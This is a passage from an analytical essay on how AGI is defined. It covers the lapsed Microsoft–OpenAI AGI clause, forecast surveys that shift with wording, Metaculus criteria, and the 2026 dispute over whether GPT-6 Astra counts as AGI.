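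Willison, Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) all concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are clearly right about the payments, and the new terms also removed the exclusive rights that AGI would have ended. But the announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research methods, and the public record does not show whether a declaration of AGI could still affect Microsoft's access to those methods.

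OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI, but the total was capped, so Microsoft could not collect an unlimited amount by preventing a verified declaration. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. The cap therefore limits OpenAI's payments, as a declaration would have, without requiring anyone to agree that AGI exists.

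### Why the clause ended

One explanation is that the concept of AGI was too vague for a contract. The companies used a board's judgement, then a sum of money, then a panel of experts as the test for AGI, which suggests that none of these satisfied both sides for long. Their leaders had also expressed doubts about the term. The Decoder notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the October deal made so much depend on it. OpenAI kept the term where no payment depended on it. Its principles, published the day before the April terms, still give its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less emphasis on AGI in them than in the charter.

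However, no panel or court is known to have tried to apply the definition and failed. Musk's lawsuit might have provided a test, but The Information reports that the judge treated it as a case about broken promises and told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case". The vagueness also cannot by itself explain the timing, because AGI was just as hard to define in October 2025, when the companies kept it in their contract, as it was six months later.

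Their commercial interests had changed more in those six months. OpenAI now had Amazon as a major investor and wanted to sell through other clouds. Directions on Microsoft says that Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April that it was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", and Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. It had reportedly listed its close ties with Microsoft as a risk (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*). PitchBook calculates that OpenAI could not cover its costs in time without the cap. The reasons the companies gave in April, certainty and flexibility, fit a commercial explanation, and most of the changes they made had nothing to do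 with defining AGI.

The vagueness probably still contributed, because it made the clause harder to keep. Drug companies often agree to payments that depend on whether a regulator approves a drug. Neither side knows whether or when approval will come, but both will recognise it if it does. An investor in OpenAI would have had to estimate not only when AGI would arrive, but also how the panel would interpret an unpublished definition and whether Microsoft would accept the result. A declaration of AGI also became easier to imagine as AI improved, and by September Brockman was speaking of an AGI era.

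The public evidence for the commercial explanation is stronger, but it consists mainly of the timing and the contract terms. The court documents that GeekWire reviewed end before the 2026 negotiations, and Musk's lawyers chose them to support his case. Neither company has said publicly that it dropped the clause because AGI was impossible to define.

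## Forecasts that change with the wording of the question

Like OpenAI's investors, people who forecast AGI have to predict both when a system will arrive and whether it will count as AGI. If experts had a single capability in mind, they should give similar dates for different descriptions of it. Researchers can check this by asking some experts about one description and the rest about another.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

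The largest check of this kind took place in October 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 15% of those they contacted. Their definitions did not use the term AGI. Separate groups of respondents answered one of two questions:

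- The task question: when will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
- The occupation question: when will it be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers?

In both cases, the instructions were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to judge what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

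Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve showing how likely the milestone was by each year, and then averaged the curves. The averaged probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Two earlier surveys had found a similar gap:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
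| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the task date moved one year earlier, while the occupation date moved 28 years later. That would be odd if both groups were thinking of the same capability. However, the samples were smaller in those years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, only some of whom answered the occupation question.

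The two dates should nearly coincide because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. If anything, the occupation date should be earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation. Unless "task" means something small and self-contained, deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces of a job together are tasks too, so a job that requires them is still a set of tasks.

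Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the task group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption could explain much of a 69-year gap only if many researchers thought such a disruption fairly likely. The occupation group had also just estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

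Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations in the preprint of the paper. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have predicted when employers would replace people, despite instructions not to. When respondents named the jobs they expected to be automated last, they most often chose computer and mathematical work, followed by science, which gives the first explanation little support.

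*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, shows that the gap is just as clear in the raw answers, so the method of averaging did not create it. When researchers were asked for the chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Adamczewski also found that estimates for full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average describes few of the respondents. He prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a single forecast of a 50% chance by 2073 but doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed. He also found evidence that other people report the task date far more often than the occupation date, so many readers probably know only the earlier one.

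Forecasts changed even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. On the task question, the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Both groups had read the same description of the milestone, so different ideas of AGI are unlikely to explain the gap. Many researchers probably had no firm date in mind and worked one out from the years or probabilities they were given.

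The answers were also inconsistent with each other. In 2023 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but the same chance of outperforming people at every task within 24 years.

### Definitions that differ in substance

Forecast dates sometimes should differ between two descriptions of AI because one requires more than the other. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of these tasks within 10 years. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. By these forecasts, AI could meet a definition that requires "most" economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does,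 decades before it meets one that requires nearly all of it.

A more recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

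1. It can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. They did not directly forecast when the system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

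The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% in the year by which experts would put the chance at 62.5%, assuming that agreement comes at all (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That year is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

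A footnote to the published summary describes the same question differently, as one about a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system at the 90th percentile could fall well short of that. If some panelists had the stricter version in mind, they would have given later dates.

In several ways this AGI is easier to build than the one in the 2023 task question. It doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and can cost more than a person. Yet the panel's date is later than 2047, despite more than two years of AI progress in between. The 90th-percentile requirement and the need for the panel to agree might explain some of this. The panel also consists of different people from those who answered the 2023 question.

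Forecasts can depend heavily on who answers. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their date is 20 years earlier than the expert panel's, even though "every" is a stricter requirement than 90%. The exercise's term for this milestone was "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace and colleagues use the same abbreviation for "high-level machine intelligence", the milestone in their task question, which includes physical work.

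No newer survey on the scale of the 2023 one appears to have come out. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, does not seem to have published them.

### Forecasts with no shared definition

Some forecasters leave the definition of AGI open. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes a 2011 poll on when AGI, "however I define it", would arrive. That wording at least made clear that respondents might mean different things by the term.

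The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction comes without a definition of AGI. Benaich scores his own predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. To score "AGI 2027", he will have to choose a definition after seeing what AI can do in 2027.

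Putting AGI forecasts on one chart can make them look more comparable than they are. FutureSearch tracks how well-known forecasters change their dates, using a common definition of AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It concedes that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website that combines its members' predictions. In January 2020 a member called Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question about the date when such a system would be built, tested and made public. A single system has to meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could supposedly meet easily. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four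 as met.

| Condition | First met by, according to Mollick |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which involves working out what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
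| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |

The table lists three different models, but the question requires one system that has all four abilities. A later model could probably combine the first three, but someone would still have to test it on all four.

The Loebner condition has become the most outdated because the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, no longer takes place. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". The question about weakly general AI is still usable because it requires only a test of the same type, but people now have to decide which tests count as equivalent. The choice matters because judges who try hard to expose a machine are much harder to fool than people having a casual chat. *On the Loebner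 Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes this condition as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

The SAT condition refers to exams from about 2015 to 2020 and allows fewer than ten of them in the training data. In 2020 a developer could plausibly have kept to that limit. But LLM developers train on huge amounts of internet text, where old exams are easy to find, and outsiders usually cannot check how many the training data includes.

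The *Montezuma's Revenge* test suited the methods of 2020, when researchers often trained programs to play Atari games by trial and error. An LLM's training data may include descriptions of every room, so its performance after 100 hours of practice would no longer measure the same kind of learning. Developers also have little commercial reason to run the test, so the condition could stay unmet because nobody has tried it under the right rules.

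In 2025 the forecast date moved later even as AI improved. The median on Metaculus was 2026 in February, 7 February 2027 in June and 17 October 2027 in October. The page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on a separate prediction market records an earlier median of 18 October 2025. One trader there explained a bet against weak AGI by citing "Montezuma's revenge" and the requirement for a unified system, so some people were evidently forecasting whether AI would meet the question's specific criteria.

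Metaculus also has a harder question about the first "general" AI system. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes both sets of conditions. The harder set consists of:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and sound
- assembling a complicated model car with robotic equipment
- at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on the exam benchmark MMLU
- solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

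The model car requirement keeps physical work in the definition, although many later definitions dropped it. The rules also allow the question to close without a demonstration if the developers make a credible statement that their system could meet the conditions, or if a three-person committee votes that it does. Forecasters therefore have to predict developers' statements and committee votes as well as AI capabilities.

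Copies of the question kept by Longterm Wiki show that the estimate moved from April 2033 on 26 February 2026 to September 2032 on 15 March, with no apparent change in the definition. The March estimate was still about five years later than the one made in October 2025 for weakly general AI.

### How many people know the term

Many people have no definition of AGI. Todd writes that only 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, and 10% of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for. The conference figure probably comes from an informal survey that the blogger nablatheta describes in *My hobby*. nablatheta stopped 38 people at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and found that 63% could expand the abbreviation, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points because the sample was so small. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".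 nablatheta repeated the survey with 115 people in 2025.

The source of the 10% figure is unclear. nablatheta did not poll the general public on the abbreviation, because early attempts to ask people on the street suggested that the result would be close to zero. The poll instead described superhuman AI and asked whether such AI would ever be possible. In mid-2025, 25% of Americans said yes, and about six months later, 35% did.

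People who know the abbreviation "AGI" may have no definition in mind, and some who have thought carefully about human-level AI may not know the abbreviation. Unfamiliarity with the term makes polls that mention "AGI" without explaining it hard to interpret, but it cannot explain the gap in Grace and colleagues' survey, which defined both milestones without using the term.

### Separating meaning from prediction

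Different meanings of "AGI" probably explain a good part of the spread between published dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave a date 25 years later when the threshold rose from 90% to 99% of tasks, and the forecasts for Metaculus's two questions are about five years apart. A forecast of "AGI 2027" that leaves the term undefined does not necessarily contradict an expert panel's forecast of 2050.

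But people disagree almost as widely when they all receive the same definition. The middle 70% of respondents in 2023 gave answers from 4% to 75% when asked for the chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 20 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on earlier rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the disagreement over dates would therefore remain even with a standard definition of AGI.

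Even these figures do not fully separate meaning from prediction, because two people can read the same sentence differently. One may take "every task" to include running a company for ten years, while another may think only of work that takes an afternoon. Respondents may not notice such differences. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of the task milestone, only 10% said "a lot".

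No published survey appears to have asked the same people both the task question and the occupation question, shown them their two answers and let them revise. If most of them moved the two dates closer together, the gap would look like an effect of wording. If they kept the dates decades apart and could name a job that would remain after machines had mastered every task, they would have two different capabilities in mind.

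## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

In 2026, some people claimed that AGI already existed, while many forecasters still expected it to be years or decades away. Four academics argued in Nature in February that it had arrived, and executives at OpenAI and Nvidia made the same claim in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Some of the disagreement that followed was about what the systems could do, and experiments could settle that, but much of it was about what a system must do to count as AGI.

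### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the answer to their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, is yes. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They thought any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they set none and reasoned from clear cases instead. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, these were people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

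Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, explains that it requires breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth means strong performance in them. The essay rejects four further demands:

- Perfection: even experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- Universality: no person can do every cognitive task, and people are not less intelligent because an octopus can control eight arms independently.
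- Human likeness: the brain may be only one of many ways to produce intelligence.
- Superintelligence: a system can be generally intelligent without exceeding people.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. At the first level, a system shows basic literacy and holds an adequate conversation. The second, expert level includes gold medals at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They concluded that the leading LLMs had reached the first two levels. Their evidence included a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) puts the comparable rate for real people at 67%.

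Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for all the evidence. People can't observe understanding in each other directly, so they infer it from conversation and problem solving, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. The main rival hypothesis is that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, in which case they should fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that critics dogmatically keep moving the predicted failure to just beyond whatever LLMs have achieved.

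They add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but human abilities tend to go together, so people can accept less evidence about each other. Evaluators have to check more of a jagged system's abilities separately.

Chen and colleagues also assume that people have general intelligence, setting aside LeCun's view that nobody does. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, called this the important step. Chen and colleagues thought Turing would have made the same assumption, but Easwaran was not convinced. He pointed out that Turing, in his 1950 paper, asks whether machines can think and hardly mentions intelligence after the title.

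Other critics think the essay's definition shifts during its argument. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies by imagining an alien that communicates only by radio, which people would surely call intelligent. Daniel Story replies that such an alien might be intelligent without being an AGI. The essay defines an AGI as able to do almost every cognitive task that people can, and controlling a body may be one of those tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise objects that the essay shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

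The slip matters most for autonomy. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not set their own goals and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start them. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions only when asked, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", so a system that acts only when asked could count as AGI under the essay's definition but not under the charter's. Both sides can therefore agree about how autonomous LLMs are and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

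### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but argues in the Daily Nous discussion that the inference should use everything they know. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but not once she learns that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, Maudlin thinks it relevant that a large team of engineers built the LLM, while another person has a brain like one's own.

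Maudlin also offers a counterexample, a gigantic table that could in principle store a good reply to every possible conversation. The table would behave intelligently, but he says only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. When another commenter asked whether results alone could ever persuade him that a machine was intelligent, he said no.

The table shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence in his sense, but it gives less reason to think that LLMs lack it. As Maudlin acknowledges, a table that covered every conversation would be larger than the visible universe, so a model that fits in a data centre must produce its answers some other way. He replies that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent. Legg and Hutter were willing to call such a table intelligent if it performed well. They and Maudlin would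 predict the same answers from it, so they disagree about what the word "intelligent" means.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as two comparable black boxes. The concept of intelligence originally comes from the example of people, whose minds nobody fully understands. Engineers designed LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting pieces of text. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain what LLMs do, without adding understanding or intelligence. To establish that a system is AGI, one would need evidence that the known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

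But knowing that a model predicts text does not explain why it solves one equation and gets another wrong. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature essay, told Johnson that researchers had built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci grants that a model's complexity makes its individual steps hard to retrace, but doesn't think this makes the model mysterious.

A bigger problem with his standard for AGI is that it is hard to see how any computer could meet it, since the program and the hardware together fully account for whatever a computer does. Yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. If "account for" means an explanation that people can follow, a system built by a poorly understood method might be an AGI until somebody worked out how it did its tasks, even though its abilities would stay the same. This is again a dispute about what the word requires,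 and Vannacci's answer ties AGI closely to how well people understand AI methods.

### Tasks that almost anyone can do

Todd accepts that current systems are impressively general but denies that they are AGIs. His case, from before Astra's release, rests on tasks at which AI was still worse than almost all people:

- managing something that takes more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom
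- finding its way around websites, or piloting a drone
- dealing with people who try to cheat it, for example when it runs a vending machine
- learning from more than about a week of experience, and judging how confident to be

This objection is stronger than pointing out that LLMs make mistakes. Chen and colleagues can reply that no person does everything, but nearly every adult can do most of the things on Todd's list. The list also consists of claims about ability, so new systems can disprove parts of it. Astra has already weakened the second item by scoring 72.6% on a computer-use test.

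Long projects remain difficult for AI. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Suppose a project consists of five 70-minute tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and fails if any task fails. If the failures are independent, the project succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A person or an AI able to notice and repair mistakes would do much better than this. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved time off too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

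Some people reply that models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and that developers only need to add the right software around them. Todd thinks the models themselves still lack some of the skills. Even if he is wrong, he says, a system that nobody has built yet is not an existing AGI.

Whether these weaknesses disqualify a system depends on how AGI is defined. Todd wants to compare AI with skilled people, because employers do not hire someone at random to do specialised work. He also has a practical reason for a strict standard. An AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that could do almost everything they do would be more like a large addition to the workforce. He worries that if people hear that AGI has already arrived and see little change around them, they will not take warnings about the second kind of system seriously.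 These reasons explain why he finds the strict meaning more useful, but they don't show that Chen and colleagues are using the term incorrectly.

### The statements about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited number of organisations and a few days later to paying subscribers. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented it as the most intelligent model in the world and highlighted near-perfect scores in advanced mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3.

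Brockman went further than the announcement, but cautiously. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered, according to Huxiu, that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he predicts that people will later date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. He gave his own opinion more plainly in an interview that the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

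Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year and that his company sells the chips AI runs on. His commercial interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

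Huang gave no definition in September, but R&D World reports that earlier in the year he counted AGI as achieved if an AI agent could create an app that was briefly popular and worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Todd could accept both statements about what agents can do and still deny that they are AGIs, because he requires much more than one successful app.

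OpenAI's charter defines AGI partly by whether a system outperforms people at most "economically valuable work." OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which uses tasks from paid occupations, measures this more directly than a mathematics test does, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. A high score would not have proved that Astra meets the definition, since a benchmark covers only some jobs and leaves out much of what people do in them. Without any score, the published results provide even less evidence about whether it does.

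Live Science reports another objection, that Astra's record scores depended heavily on optimised prompts and that opaque testing made its reliability hard to judge. Independent tests can resolve this dispute about ability, but whether a high score would make Astra an AGI is a separate question. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

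Huxiu goes further and concludes from the continuing arguments over Astra that AGI has not arrived. It argues that they would have stopped if a system had really crossed the threshold. That would follow if everyone used the same threshold, but Huxiu itself describes four incompatible definitions, and people who hold different ones could keep arguing even about a far more capable system.

### The AGI Society's comparison

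A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which represents the research community that grew up around the term, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

The table sets some of the tests that the Society discusses beside the closest results.

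| Test | What a system has to do | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Pass for a person in conversation | GPT-4.5 did so in 73% of conversations |
| Lovelace Test (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci) | Originate something that its designers cannot explain from its design | The Society cites earlier GPT models |
| Robot Student Test (Goertzel) | Enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree | LLMs have passed degree-level exams without attending classes |
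| Employment Test (Nilsson) | Do an economically important job at least as well as people | Astra scored 41.4% on a benchmark of office workflows |
| Coffee test (Wozniak) | Make coffee in a stranger's home | A language model cannot take the test without a robot |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

Only the last row reports Astra's result on the proposed test. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relies on results from earlier models. Astra could probably pass for a person at least as often as GPT-4.5 did, but developers change many things between models, so only repeating the experiment with Astra would confirm this. Where nobody has run a test, the missing result supports neither Brockman nor his critics.

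Even if Astra took the tests, people could still dispute several of the results. The Lovelace Test depends on what counts as an explanation. If designers can explain a poem by saying that the model predicts text, as Vannacci might, no LLM will ever pass, but if they have to explain why the model chose those particular words, LLMs may pass with almost everything they write. The Employment Test, at least as *Artificial general intelligence* describes it, requires only one job, so a narrow system that did only that job could pass. To pass the Robot Student Test, a system would have to keep up with courses for several years as well as pass exams, and that sustained work resembles the long projects on Todd's list.

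Astra's other scores were mixed. Using tools, it got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It got 57.9% on a test of command-line work. Few people could match the first result, so a score far below 100% doesn't by itself mean a system is below human level.

The Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra then formalised the proof, translating it into a form that a computer can check, and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of Astra's ability to find it.

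Suppose a company has three models that each pass four out of ten tests and together cover all ten. Someone who credits the company's "AI" with every result will report a perfect score, although no model passed more than four. Even if the company connected the three into one system, that system would still need to be tested. In OpenAI's case, the stronger internal model may well have been able to do everything Astra does. If so, a single system with both sets of abilities already existed, but outsiders had no results for it. The Society's warning is about evidence for abilities, and it applies under any definition of AGI.

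### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed instead to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks at three levels of difficulty.

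| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
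| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks so the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

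The rules address two problems that other tests have had. First, an untried task does not automatically count as a failure, because the judges can ask whether success is feasible at a modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Second, "10 completely separate systems" would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, as a person would study screenplays before writing one, but they may not build an entirely new system for each task.

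When OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*). *2025 in AI predictions* scored the tasks at the end of 2025 and describes the reading comprehension task as one that AI could perhaps do. These assessments may differ because the wording of the tasks leaves room for judgement. For example, a system has to answer questions about a novel "reliably".

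Astra's known results are relevant to two of the tasks. It learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the suggested test in the bet, after a clarification, is to try 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and require success on all of them. Neither result settles whether Astra can do the task, but a panel could settle both questions by running the tests, so this part of the dispute is about what Astra can do.

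Forrester objects to the term AGI because it thinks several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he had signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues too, which refers to a well-educated adult. The scoring supports the first complaint. Only six tasks belong to the two lower levels, so a system needs at least two from the top level to reach eight, which hardly any well-educated adult could do.

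The bet is therefore much more useful for confirming generality than for ruling it out. A system that completed eight tasks would be hard to dismiss as narrow. One that completed all six easier tasks but none of the others would fail, although it could do things most people would take as signs of general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage never claimed that a system with fewer than eight successes could not be an AGI, and Marcus's use of the bet against Huang works only as a demand for evidence.

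### Generality without human-level skill

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the announcements of September 2026 came years late. He and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI was here. In Musser's article, he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. He considers pocket calculators superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs general even though they could barely form sentences.

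Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He reasons that knowing something about chemistry or families helps a system continue a sentence about a chemical reaction or a family quarrel. In humans, however, some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He replies that LLMs have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do badly.

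The evidence is mixed on how much ability comes with language. LLMs do many things that nobody directly trained them to do, but their trouble with picture puzzles suggests that some abilities do not come with language alone. Agüera y Arcas's dispute with Todd is mostly about the term "AGI", because Todd also describes current systems as general but requires human-level skill as well. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, Astra's release did not affect whether AGI exists.

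Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher now at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects that LLMs have to read the whole internet and use vast computing power to answer a simple question. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human brain, read far less than people do, and still learn and reason better.

Nobody disputes that LLMs read far more than any person, but Bach and Chen's group disagree about whether this matters. The Nature essay compares two chess masters who now play equally well, although one took ten years to reach a level that the other reached in one. This is a good answer to Bach if intelligence means what a system can do, but not if it means how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet believes. Bach's standard is also stricter than human level, so a machine that learned as quickly as a child from the same amount of experience would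 still not meet it.

Goertzel, who helped to establish the term, has consistently denied that LLMs qualify. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* reports that in 2025 he praised GPT‑5 Pro as "a remarkable technical achievement" and found it useful for formatting research papers. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His role in establishing the term does not settle the question, because Semafor reported in April 2026 that the physicist who invented it, presumably Gubrud, had said that AGI was already here.

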